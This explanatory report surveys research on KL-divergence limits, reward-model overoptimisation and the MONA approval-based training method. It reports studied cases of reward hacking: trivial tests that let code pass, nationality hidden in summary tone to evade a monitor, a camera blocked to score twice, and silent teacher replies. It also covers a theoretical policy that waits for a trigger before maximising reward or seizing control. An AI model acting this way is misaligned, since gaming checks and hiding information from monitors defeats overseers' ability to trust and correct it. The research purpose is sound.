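A penalty that lowers scores on the training task may still preserve other abilities. Hong, Guo and colleagues tested this in *APO* (2025) by training Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that handles text and images, on visual reasoning problems. They measured its accuracy on MathVista and MathVerse, two tests of mathematics with pictures and diagrams.

| Training | MathVista (%) | MathVerse (%) |
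|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 57.8 | 35.0 |
| No penalty | 64.1 | 38.9 |
| Fixed penalty | 60.5 | 37.5 |
| Penalty adjusted for difficulty | 66.1 | 40.1 |

Training added 6.3 points on MathVista without a penalty but only 2.7 with the fixed penalty, so the penalty removed more than half of the gain. The loss was concentrated in some skills. Accuracy on statistical questions fell from 78.1% to 69.4%, while accuracy on general questions about images rose slightly.

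On broader tests of image understanding, however, the model trained with the penalty consistently did better. The unpenalised model learned faster at first, but its reasoning scores later declined and varied more between checkpoints. Hong and colleagues conclude that it was forgetting what it had learned before.

Shah and colleagues, by contrast, found that tighter penalties hurt performance even on tests outside the training subject. The choice of tests may explain the difference. College physics and chemistry questions require much the same step-by-step working as mathematics, so a model that learns more mathematics may also improve at them. Interpreting everyday images depends on skills that the reasoning training did not cover.

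The last row of the table shows that a penalty need not treat every answer alike. Hong and colleagues reduced it for correct answers to questions that the model usually got wrong. Their formula multiplies the normal penalty by

1 − exp(e · (d − 1))

where d is the share of the model's attempts at the question that failed. If seven of eight attempts are correct, those seven carry 91% of the normal penalty. If only one is correct, it carries 29%. In terms of the earlier delivery example, the unusual route gets a discount once someone has checked that it works. This version beat both the fixed penalty and no penalty on reasoning. A fuller version, which also discouraged long wrong answers, improved on the original model in general image tests too.

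### Runs that failed without a penalty

Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, got the opposite result from DAPO. They trained two Qwen2-VL models to answer questions about videos of rooms, such as how many chairs there were or how far apart two objects stood. Training easily collapsed when the KL coefficient β was 0, but a coefficient of just 0.0001 prevented this.

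With the small penalty, the 2B model's average score on VSI-bench, a test of spatial understanding in videos, rose from 23.3 to 35.4, and the 7B model's rose from 32.2 to 40.7. These gains show that training worked with the penalty, but not how much the penalty contributed. Liao and colleagues suggest that spatial problems may be unusual in needing the penalty.

They also saw reward hacking. One version of the training rewarded the model for writing down its observations before it answered, but some replies met the format requirement while leaving out the observations. When the researchers added a reward for length, the model padded its replies with extra formatting tags. A KL coefficient of 0.0001 could hardly discourage this, because even a reply that the reference model would give once in a million times would lose only 0.0014 points.

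Shah and colleagues found a more general use for small penalties, which can stabilize training when a model learns from answers that an older version of itself wrote. This happens in large training runs, which often save time by letting some machines generate answers while others update the model. The researchers simulated long delays between the two steps while training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on arithmetic puzzles. Training was unstable without a penalty, but a coefficient of 0.005 kept it stable if they used one of the two sound ways of applying it. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on competition mathematics.

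### Moving the reference during training

Some developers keep the model near a reference for a while, then replace the reference with the latest version of the model and continue training. Shah and colleagues cite earlier work in which regularly replacing the reference closed the performance gap between training with and without a KL penalty.

Huang and colleagues tested resetting the reference model as part of ARMOR, which uses that model for examples instead of a KL penalty. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, resetting every 80, 120 or 160 steps led to a higher peak than never resetting. Qwen3-8B-Base improved quickly with a reset after every step but eventually became unstable. The best schedule was to reset at every step for the first 180 steps and then freeze the reference. The model's average mathematics score rose from 45.6% to 54.3%.

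Resets recover performance by removing the limit on total drift. Suppose the original reference gives a certain answer once in a million times. In each of six phases, the policy becomes ten times as likely to give that answer, and the developer then resets the reference to the current policy. The divergences in the first five phases add up to only 0.16 nats. The sixth phase, which takes the answer from 10% to certainty, adds 2.3 nats. The final policy's divergence from the original reference is 13.8 nats. A developer who checked only the divergence within each phase would see a model that had always stayed close to its reference, even though it now always gives an answer that the original almost never gave.

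### Protecting only the correct answers

*APO* adjusted how strongly the penalty applies to different answers. A method from 2026 instead changes what the penalty measures. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes from researchers at the Chinese company Meituan and Nanyang Technological University. They want models to learn new tasks without forgetting old ones, and they start by splitting the forward KL into three parts:

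KL(π₀‖π) = KL(Z₀‖Z) + Z₀ · KL(π₀⁺‖π⁺) + (1 − Z₀) · KL(π₀⁻‖π⁻)

Z₀ and Z are the probabilities that the reference and the policy answer correctly. Plus signs mark distributions over correct answers, and minus signs mark distributions over wrong ones. The first term therefore keeps the policy's success rate close to the reference's, and the last keeps its mistakes similar to the reference's. Only the middle term protects the variety of good solutions. The new method, CoKL, keeps only that term.

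Suppose the reference model solves a problem with method A 8% of the time and method B 2% of the time, and fails the other 90%. A policy that uses A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time never fails and keeps the same 4:1 ratio between the methods. The ordinary KL penalty for this policy is 2.3 nats, while the CoKL penalty is zero. If the policy almost entirely stops using method B, the CoKL penalty is large.

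The researchers prove that if the reference makes mistakes, a penalty on the whole distribution, in either direction, always leaves the best policy short of perfect accuracy. The size of the shortfall depends on the direction. For a question the reference gets right 10% of the time, with β = 0.1, the shortfall is 0.04 percentage points under the ordinary penalty and about 9 points under a forward KL penalty. GRPO's penalty behaves roughly like forward KL applied one token at a time, which may help explain why Shah and colleagues got better scores with the ordinary penalty.

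To apply CoKL, a developer samples answers from the reference model before training, checks them and stores the correct ones. The researchers report that in experiments with models of several sizes, CoKL balanced new and old skills better than existing penalties did.

### What this implies for human-familiar plans

The reference models in these experiments are poor stand-ins for people. NAVER's had trained on long chains of reasoning written by the company's own models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning, so a penalty for moving away from it keeps a model close to another AI. In the ARMOR experiments, the reference model had already been through 140 steps of reinforcement learning.

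KL divergence also does not distinguish an unfamiliar plan from an unfamiliar way of writing one down. A model that learns to write answers three times as long and check each line twice may move far from its reference model while using only textbook methods. A strong penalty would lower its score without excluding any strategy that a mathematician would find strange. The experiments measured accuracy but not whether people would recognise the methods, so they cannot show how much of the lost accuracy came from excluding unfamiliar plans. Whether training finds solutions that the original model could not produce is a separate question.

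Most of these researchers chose their coefficients to get high scores and stable training, and tested them on problems where an automatic check supplied the reward. In that setting, as in the clinic example after the reward is repaired, the penalty's drawbacks are easier to see than its benefits. The results do not show what would happen if a developer removed the penalty from a model that pursues a flawed reward, and NAVER kept a strong penalty when it trained on human preferences.

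The capability lost at a given KL coefficient depends on how often the reference model already succeeds, so a figure from one model and set of problems does not carry over to another. Most of these experiments also used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

The experiments support the narrower conclusion that a model loses correct answers, ones an automatic check would have accepted, when it is restricted according to how likely its answers were beforehand and the restriction is strong enough to matter. *APO* and CoKL recover some of that loss by using the check to decide which unlikely answers to allow. This moves the restriction from the first sense of "familiar" toward the second, in which a plan counts if people can see that it is good. It works for mathematics because a final answer is easy to check. For a business strategy or a medical treatment plan, a person would have to judge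 which unlikely proposals to allow.

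## How tight must a KL limit be before it prevents harm?

When the reward is flawed, a KL limit can leave the developer better off, but only if it is tight enough to stop the AI from exploiting the flaw. A tighter limit also excludes more good plans.

### When further optimisation makes answers worse

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true value changes as a language model moves away from its reference policy. They used scores from a reward model with 6 billion parameters, instead of human judgments, as the measure of true value. They had this model label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised GPT-3 models, which are far weaker than today's models, against the smaller reward models.

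True value rose at first and later fell, while the small reward models' scores kept climbing. With d standing for √KL, these formulas fit the results:

best-of-n sampling: true value = d · (α − β · d)
reinforcement learning: true value = d · (α − β · ln d)

Zero is the reference policy's average. The numbers α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data, and here β has nothing to do with the KL penalty. Setting the slope to zero gives the divergence at which true value peaks:

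best-of-n sampling: KL = (α / 2β)²
reinforcement learning: KL = exp(2α/β − 2)

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. The formula then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

The formulas also show what a developer loses by missing the peak. The percentages below hold for any positive α and β.

| KL divergence, as a multiple of the best value | Share of the peak gain, best-of-n | Share of the peak gain, reinforcement learning |
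|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 75% | 85% |
| 1/2 | 91% | 95% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 83% | 92% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 8 | −234% | −11% |

A KL limit that is moderately too tight sacrifices little true value. A developer who stops at half the divergence where true value peaks loses less than a tenth of the gain. With best-of-n sampling, going to four times that divergence loses all of it. Tightening the limit from beyond the peak back toward it sacrifices no true value.

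Gao and colleagues attribute most of this fall to patterns that hold among ordinary answers but fail among extreme ones. For instance, longer answers may be better in the training data, so the reward model scores length highly even when an answer is far too long. Random errors alone would not produce the fall. If the score were true value plus independent noise with the same variance, both normally distributed, true value would keep rising by half a point on average for each extra point of score.

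The KL divergence at which true value peaks differs between methods. Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same point. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had the same effect as stopping early, because true value depended only on how far the model had moved. The researchers suspect that other training settings would change this result. Language model size mattered little, since models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence.

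### More human data loosens the limit slowly

A reward model trained on more comparisons should be reliable further from the reference policy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much further. M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers, and only some fraction p of those answers is relevant to a given prompt. The data give no information about any other answer, so the most a policy can do is choose the best of about 2pM. If answers' values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, this limits the gain in the same way as the KL ceiling in the second section:

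average gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{KL, ln(1 + 2pM)})

A KL budget should therefore be roughly ln(pM). A much larger budget adds no true value that the data can support, and it gives the policy more room to exploit the reward model's errors. If p stays the same, raising M from 600 to 300,000 justifies adding only 6.2 nats to the budget. If every comparison were relevant to every prompt, this 500-fold increase in data would raise the ceiling from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations.

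To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on its choices. The highest true value they could reach grew in line with √(ln M). For the smallest reward model, ln M fitted almost as well, but M and √M did not. The pattern held when random noise changed a third of the labels. The experiments selected or reweighted sampled answers instead of training a new policy, so the result still needs testing in full training runs.

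Developers can also collect new comparisons as the policy changes. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, adds β · d · ln k to true value.

### Limits that improve on the reference policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) also tested limits on tasks outside language. In each task, the measured reward correlated with true value while the AI behaved like the reference policy, but the correlation broke down when training maximised the reward.

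In one traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars shared the road with human drivers. The measured reward was average speed, but the true goal was short journeys for everyone. Without a KL limit, the self-driving cars blocked the slip roads. This kept motorway traffic moving freely and raised the average speed, but the cars behind them waited indefinitely.

The table gives the median true value over five training runs, and higher numbers are better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

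| Task | Reference policy | No limit | KL penalty on actions | Best limit tried | Trained on true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

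In all five tasks, the unrestricted AI did worse than the reference policy, and the best restricted AI did better than the reference policy. These results are somewhat optimistic because they use the penalty strength that gave the highest true value, and a developer could not measure true value directly.

The last column shows how much value was not achieved. With the best limit, the policy achieved about 85% of the available improvement over the reference policy in traffic control and insulin dosing, but only 21% in the pandemic task. Some of that shortfall comes from the flawed reward, so removing the limit would not recover that part.

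The usual KL penalty, which compares actions, did not help with insulin dosing. The measured reward put weight on the cost of insulin, so the AI gave slightly less at each step. Each dose was close to the reference policy's, but over time patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range. A penalty that also compared the situations the two policies reached was more effective.

Laidlaw and colleagues also replaced KL divergence with chi-squared divergence, χ², which is the average of π/π₀ − 1 over the trained policy's choices. It rises much faster for rare choices. Always choosing a one-in-a-million plan has a KL divergence of 13.8 nats but a chi-squared divergence of nearly a million. Applied to situations and actions together, it gives a guarantee:

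true gain ≥ (1/r) · (measured gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

Both gains are in standard deviations under the reference policy, and r is the correlation between measured reward and true value under that policy. If r = 0.8, a measured gain of 0.9 at χ² = 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375. If further training raises the measured gain to 1.1 but χ² to 4, the guaranteed minimum falls to −0.125, so the policy may be worse than the reference. A developer who can estimate r can use this bound to decide when to stop training.

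### Why an imitation of people is a weak safeguard

Gao and colleagues warn that a well-aimed change could substantially alter a model's behaviour within a small KL budget. Cohen and colleagues explain why this is especially dangerous when the reference policy imitates trusted people.

Suppose people never wire money to a stranger, but a model trained to imitate them gives this action a probability of one in a thousand. An AI that wires money at that same rate can have zero KL divergence from the model, even though its KL divergence from people is infinite. Imitation training mainly ensures that the model gives enough probability to what people do, and does much less to remove the small probabilities it gives to things they would never do.

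Cohen and colleagues prove that this problem persists even for an ideal imitator. The imitator starts with every computer program that might describe how people behave. It halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length and discards programs that conflict with the data.

For every program that describes people well, a slightly longer one behaves identically until some unprecedented event, such as the first message in a newly invented language, and then switches to maximising reward. The human data provide no evidence against the longer program, because the two have made the same predictions so far. If the switch takes 20 extra bits, the imitator must assign it a probability of about one in a million. An AI can therefore wait for the event and then pursue maximum reward, using about 13.9 nats of its KL limit.

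That KL divergence does not depend on how much human data the imitator has seen. More data leave fewer simple events that have never happened, but the complexity of the simplest remaining one grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The 20-bit figure is invented. The real switch would need code for planning and for recognising the event, and if it took 1,000 bits, it would use 693 nats of the KL budget. But the budget in the theorem covers the AI's whole lifetime. An agent that writes a million tokens with an average divergence of 0.001 nats per token uses 1,000 nats, so a per-token limit that looks strict can still leave room for the switch.

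The theorem shows that a policy with nearly maximum reward fits within the budget, but it doesn't show that training will find it. The theorem also matters for safety only if such a policy would be dangerous. Cohen and colleagues think this is plausible for a capable agent in the real world, because the surest way to keep its reward at the maximum may be to take control of the reward and stop people from interfering.

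Other measures of distance can be worse than KL. Total variation distance, for example, measures how much probability has moved from some actions to others, however rare those actions were. Under a total variation limit, only the actions that maximise measured reward become more likely, even when the reference perfectly copies a trusted person.

### The teacher that stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same weakness in a real language model, Mixtral. They trained an AI to play a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. The teacher earned more reward when a separate, small model rated the student's replies as more positive. Mixtral was also the reference policy, and each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

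A fixed penalty per token worked poorly in this task because either the AI found a strategy with a reward high enough to outweigh the penalty, or the penalty was so strong that the AI learned nothing. The researchers instead built a network that could not exceed a total KL limit of 10 or 20 nats.

The AI learned to send empty messages, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, so a long silent exchange reliably earned points. The first few empty messages used most of the AI's KL budget. After that, Mixtral assigned a high probability to further silence, so staying silent used very little of the budget. With a budget of 20 nats, the AI also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more replies into the conversation.

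GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of conversations without knowing the human ideal, so its verdicts are a rough guide to quality.

| Comparison | Which was better? | Which was more complex or unpredictable? |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Mixtral against the 10-nat AI | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| Untrained Mixtral against the 20-nat AI | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| 10-nat AI against the 20-nat AI | 10-nat AI, 82.3% | 10-nat AI, 85.7% |

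A KL budget of 10 nats lets an AI always follow a pattern that the reference model produces in about one of every 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student's remarks with silence. If they are right, the AI's divergence from human behaviour is larger than its measured divergence from Mixtral.

In longer conversations with the same total KL budget, the 10-nat AI sent empty messages about as often as in shorter ones, and the 20-nat AI sent them more often, although the average divergence per token was lower. The researchers therefore advise developers to monitor total divergence.

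The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that an AI can use a modest KL budget to push an imitation into simple behaviour that people would rarely show. It does not confirm that strategies with nearly maximum reward are generally simple, since silence was both simple and well rewarded here. The behaviour was bad but not catastrophic, and neither Mixtral nor the training was strong enough to test the predicted danger directly. The experiment tested only two budgets, so it shows that 10 nats was too loose for this task but not what limit would have been tight enough.

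Tightening the limit further could greatly reduce capability. Suppose a developer cuts it from 10 nats to 1. If values are normally distributed, the maximum average gain falls from 4.5 standard deviations to 1.4. In a task where the reference succeeds once in 10,000 tries, the highest possible success rate falls from 100% to about 16%.

### When the reward's errors have heavy tails

If the reward's errors have heavy tails, no KL limit above zero is tight enough, because a policy can earn a very high but worthless score with almost no divergence (see the second section).

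Kwa and colleagues prove a more hopeful result for errors that are light-tailed and independent of true value. If true value has no upper limit, it grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens, so a tight restriction loses real benefit.

They tested two openly available reward models to see which case applies. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for strings of text that the larger model, Starling 7B, would score too highly. Using the best string 1% of the time would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03, a very small gain for that much divergence.

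Light tails alone do not make a loose limit safe, because errors may depend on an answer's true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the reward scores very good and very bad answers exactly but makes large random errors on mediocre ones. The errors average zero at every level of quality. Even so, the highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre answers that were overrated by chance, so strong optimisation brings the AI back to average quality. They suspect that some dependence between error and true value explains why Gao and colleagues saw true value fall.

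Capping the reward removes the heavy tail, but it can hurt performance when the rare large outcomes are real. Financial returns have heavy tails, and a capped reward gives a trading AI no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one, or a good trade from an extraordinary one. Capping the reward is therefore most harmful, and a KL limit least trustworthy, in the tasks where unusual plans are worth most.

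### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the reference policy with a pessimistic imitator instead of tightening the KL limit. The design comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the person it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. With the remaining probability, it asks the person what to do.

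Suppose two models of an office worker remain plausible:

| Action | Model A | Model B | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to the customer | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Pass the message to a manager | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Delete the customer's file | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Ask the worker | – | – | 30% |

As long as the set includes a correct model of the worker, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the worker would. The KL formula divides by the reference probability, so a lower reference probability can only raise the divergence. Any policy within a given KL limit of the imitator is therefore within the same limit of the worker. If the worker would never delete the file, no finite KL limit allows the AI to delete it.

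The guarantee holds with high probability if the correct model was among the initial candidates and the imitator is cautious enough about discarding candidates. With a finite budget, it also rules out excellent plans that the worker would never choose, just as it rules out deleting the file.

The AI must be able to stop and ask, so the method uses human time. The probability of asking falls toward zero, because the sum of its cubes over all time is finite, but it can fall slowly. If it fell slightly faster than one over the cube root of the number of decisions, it could be close to 1% at the millionth decision, after roughly 15,000 questions. The result also concerns an imitator acting alone, whereas an AI that optimises a reward might seek out situations in which the models disagree, and so have to ask more often.

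In a small simulation, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda had the imitator choose restaurants for three demanding clients of a travel agency. The imitator started with about half a million possible models of the human agent. Across 20 runs, it asked an average of 487 questions in 32,768 time steps, or about one for every 25 recommendations, and no client left. Real human behaviour is far harder to describe than this agent's, which depended on only 12 numbers.

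Nobody yet knows how to build a pessimistic imitator for a large language model. Several separately trained models might approximate the set of plausible models, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the models cover every important possibility. They also concede that keeping an AI's behavior close to people's could limit what a superhuman system achieves. Their paper offers a roadmap to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman" performance, but "no roadmap to A+ performance".

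### Could a pessimistic AI outperform its mentor?

An earlier design gives some reason to expect better-than-human results. The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) is pessimistic in its beliefs about the world instead of its beliefs about a person. It collects the most probable models of the world until they cover, say, 99% of its belief, then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across those models. If a human mentor seems likely to do much better, it lets the mentor choose.

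Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent eventually performs at least as well as its mentor, and that its probability of asking for help falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause a given kind of event. The proof uses a model that matches the real world until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until the event happens, no observation can refute this model, so the agent avoids the event. The argument against the ideal imitator also relied on an untested possibility, but there it gave the AI room to misbehave.

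A pessimistic agent can still do more than copy its mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads earns 1 point while tails earns half a point. However pessimistic the agent is, it eventually chooses heads more than half the time.

Cohen and Hutter argue only informally that, on realistic tasks, a fairly pessimistic agent should "still modestly exceed a human mentor" unless performance drops abruptly as pessimism increases. Their reasoning is that an agent with no pessimism would plan almost optimally given its evidence, and people clearly do not. They tentatively suggest that people "very often" fail to exploit a pattern that is 99% likely to be real given what they have seen.

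This is a plausible source of gains, but it favours plans that existing evidence already supports. The guarantee about unprecedented events also applies to beneficial ones. In the clinic example, a sufficiently pessimistic agent could refuse to be the first to use the strange booking order, even though it would shorten the wait. Once a manager had tried it, the guarantee would no longer rule it out.

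## What does approval-based training give up?

Approval-based training gives up plans that work for reasons the overseer cannot see, along with anything the AI could have learned from the results of its actions. It can still keep an unlikely plan that a KL limit would rule out, as long as the overseer can see in advance why each step helps.

### How MONA works

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action that maximises

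r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + the expected sum of γ^(j−i) · r(sⱼ, aⱼ) over all later steps j

Here sᵢ is the situation at step i, aᵢ is the action, r is the reward, and γ is a number up to 1 that can make later rewards count for less. Because the sum includes rewards from later steps, an AI trained on it learns to prepare for those rewards, whether or not anyone understands how the preparation leads to them.

MONA drops that sum. Farquhar and colleagues train the AI to maximise

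rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is the approval, which is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. This estimate makes the approval non-myopic, although the optimisation is myopic because it covers only the current step. The overseer can be a person, a hand-written formula or another AI, but the approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action.

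In a hypothetical example, an AI must write ten tests for a program and then write the program. The overseer gives a reward of 0.1 for correct tests, without checking whether they cover the difficult cases. For the program, the AI receives a reward equal to the fraction of those tests it passes.

| First step | Reward now | Expected reward at the second step | What ordinary training compares | What MONA compares |
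|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Trivial tests | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training pushes the AI toward trivial tests. MONA rewards trivial and thorough tests equally, so it gives the AI no incentive to change its initial testing habits. An overseer who also valued coverage would reward thorough tests more.

Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram to prove that MONA removes the incentive for multi-step reward hacking, which requires at least two steps that would not benefit the AI on their own. Ordinary training lets an AI gain by influencing every later situation and reward, while MONA lets it gain only by influencing the current ones.

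The AI can still earn reward from a trick that fits inside one step. In the coding example, it could write a program that simply lists the expected answer to each test. It can also earn reward by making a step look better to the overseer than it is.

### What the experiments measured

Farquhar and colleagues ran the coding task with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024. The model was already good at such problems, so they told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for training to improve it. Another copy of the model graded the tests for correctness but not coverage. Both training methods used the same scores.

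After about 500 training steps, the ordinary version was writing the same trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list of numbers, it tested only a list already in order, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA version sorted the list. It earned less measured reward, which is the lower score mentioned in the first section, but it did better on the held-back tests.

The loan experiment quantifies the forgone reward. An AI summarised a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always matched the correct decision, while cash flow (whether income exceeded expenses) matched it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point. The best average score without nationality was therefore 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4, compared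 with 1.0 when using it.

Ordinary training raised the score above 0.4, even though a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality almost never found one. The AI had learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher's finances more favourably than an English teacher's, although their figures were identical and showed income barely above expenses. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, the ordinary version's score fell sharply, but the MONA version's did not.

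MONA reached a measured reward of roughly 0.4, so it gave up as much as 0.6 points. The designers did not want that extra reward, because it came from a factor they had ruled out. In this invented world, a lender that ignored the factor would make more bad loans, but the designers accepted that for the sake of fairness.

The third experiment used a gridworld of 16 squares with two boxes and a hole. Each box pushed into the hole earned 1 point, though the designers wanted only one box there, and each move subtracted 0.01. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box entering the hole. An AI could block the camera's view with a box, then push both boxes into the hole and earn the point twice.

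Here the researchers varied the optimisation horizon, meaning the number of steps over which training adds up rewards, and added random noise to the approval to imitate a poor overseer. With accurate approval and a one-step horizon, the AI did what the designers intended. Longer horizons made it more likely to block the camera. With noisy approval and a one-step horizon, the AI did the intended task less consistently, and it needed a longer horizon to do well. Even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave strong performance and no hacking. With no approval, the AI needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all.

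This experiment comes closest to measuring lost true value, because an AI that never gets a box into the hole is useless. But the loss comes from the overseer's mistakes, so an overseer with better judgment would remove it.

Another experiment was inconclusive because ordinary training did not produce the long-term plan the researchers expected. Two AIs bid against each other in a series of auctions, where they could have profited by taking turns winning at very low prices. During ordinary training, they tried several ways of coordinating, including encoding their limits in the size of their opening bids, but settled on competitive bidding, as they did under MONA.

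None of these experiments measures what an AI loses when it gives up a good plan that people cannot understand. In each of the three main tasks, a person could describe the best behaviour in a sentence: write proper tests and working code, judge the applicant's cash flow, or push one box into the hole. Measuring the loss would require a task where the true value is known and some of the best plans look wrong to the overseer.

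### What a developer can adjust

A developer first has to choose the size of a step, which might be one turn of a conversation or one request to a website. A larger step gives the AI more freedom to find its own way of doing something, but also more room to hide a trick. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately, as long as no single step could do unacceptable harm. They warn that this may require very short steps for strongly superhuman systems.

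In the comments on Farquhar and colleagues' blog post, one of the researchers suggested that an AI using a computer could work in steps of perhaps 100 small actions, such as clicks, with the overseer seeing the immediate result of each step. If a careless overseer approves a click on a restaurant's menu when the task is to book a table, the AI can go back at the next step. On this account, occasional mistaken approvals slow an agent down but don't make it useless.

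The optimisation horizon can also lie anywhere between MONA and ordinary training. With M extra steps of look-ahead, the AI maximises

the expected sum of γ^(j−i) · rᴵ(sⱼ, aⱼ) from step i to step i + M, plus the approval at step i + M + 1

A longer horizon usually produces a more capable AI, because the AI learns to plan ahead more from real results and less from the overseer. It also lets the AI learn tricks that take more steps. In a version of the gridworld where the AI needed up to three boxes to block the camera, the researchers could safely use a longer horizon than when one box was enough. A developer would not normally know how many steps the shortest trick takes, so they would have to choose a shorter horizon to be safe.

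Looking further ahead does not always earn an AI a higher score. Farquhar and colleagues construct a decision problem in which an AI that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead loses 91, because the path that looks better over two steps is worse overall.

The capability lost to a short training horizon depends on how long useful plans are and how far ahead ordinary training optimizes. Rohin Shah, a senior author of the MONA paper who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, said in a December 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin that developers were then running reinforcement learning over horizons of a week at most. In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith argues that training models to pursue long-term goals makes dangerous long-term motives more likely, and asks whether developers need such training.

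The last choice is how far approval may depend on outcomes. The table lists the options Farquhar and colleagues describe, roughly from safest to least safe.

| Basis for approving a step | Plans that can earn approval | Tricks that can return |
|---|---|---|
| It fits a plan the overseer could finish alone | Only plans the overseer could carry out | Tricks within one step |
| The overseer predicts that it will be useful | Plans whose benefits the overseer can see | Tricks within one step |
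| A market or research team predicts that it will be useful | Plans those forecasters can see will score well | Tricks that forecasters notice but do not report |
| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator and scores the result | Plans the overseer would complete successfully | Tricks that the overseer completes unknowingly |
| The AI finishes the task in a simulator | Almost anything that works in the simulator | Any trick that works in the simulator |
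| The AI finishes the task in the real world | Everything open to ordinary training | Everything open to ordinary training |

The loan experiment shows how quickly the benefit can disappear. In one variant, the researchers had a frozen model decide on the loan from each summary and used its score as the approval. The AI again learned to signal nationality through tone, and the frozen model responded to the signal even though no one had trained it to.

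This restriction also adds expense. Developers have several ways to score individual steps automatically by working backwards from results, but MONA rules them out, so developers have to pay for judgements of those steps instead.

### A learned overseer in 2026

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of MONA at realistic scale. One of the original researchers said in the comments on Farquhar and colleagues' post that they had first tried more realistic settings but found it very hard to get any multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models. The core team has since moved on to other projects.

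In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) used the same gridworld with a less idealised overseer. The original approval scores came from a policy that could already do the task properly. Heath instead trained two simple classifiers on examples, one to predict whether a step belonged to the intended behaviour and one to predict whether it belonged to the camera trick. The approval score was the difference between their predictions.

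| Training | Intended behaviour | Camera trick |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 7.7% | 91.5% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 99.9% | 0% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 11.9% | 0% |

Much of the fall from 99.9% to 11.9% may reflect a lack of training rather than a loss of capability. The run with learned approval lasted 1,536 steps, while the original runs, which supplied the figures in the first two rows, lasted about a million. Heath ran most settings only once. The absence of hacking is weak evidence too, since an AI that can hardly do the task has little chance to learn to hack it. Heath acknowledges that the classifiers may have been too poor to teach any coherent behaviour, good or bad.

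### Can the AI outperform the people who approve its steps?

Farquhar and colleagues think MONA could produce strongly superhuman AI. They support this partly with a proof that it can improve on imitation. Suppose the overseer scores each action by how much reward an expert would collect after it. The expert's own next action is one of the options, so the highest-scoring action must be at least as good. The same is true at every later step, so the AI's expected total reward is at least as high as the expert's.

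As a rough analogy, suppose a chess player can look at any position and say how often she would win from there. If she applied that judgement to every legal move, rather than just the two or three that occur to her, she would play at least as well as before and probably better.

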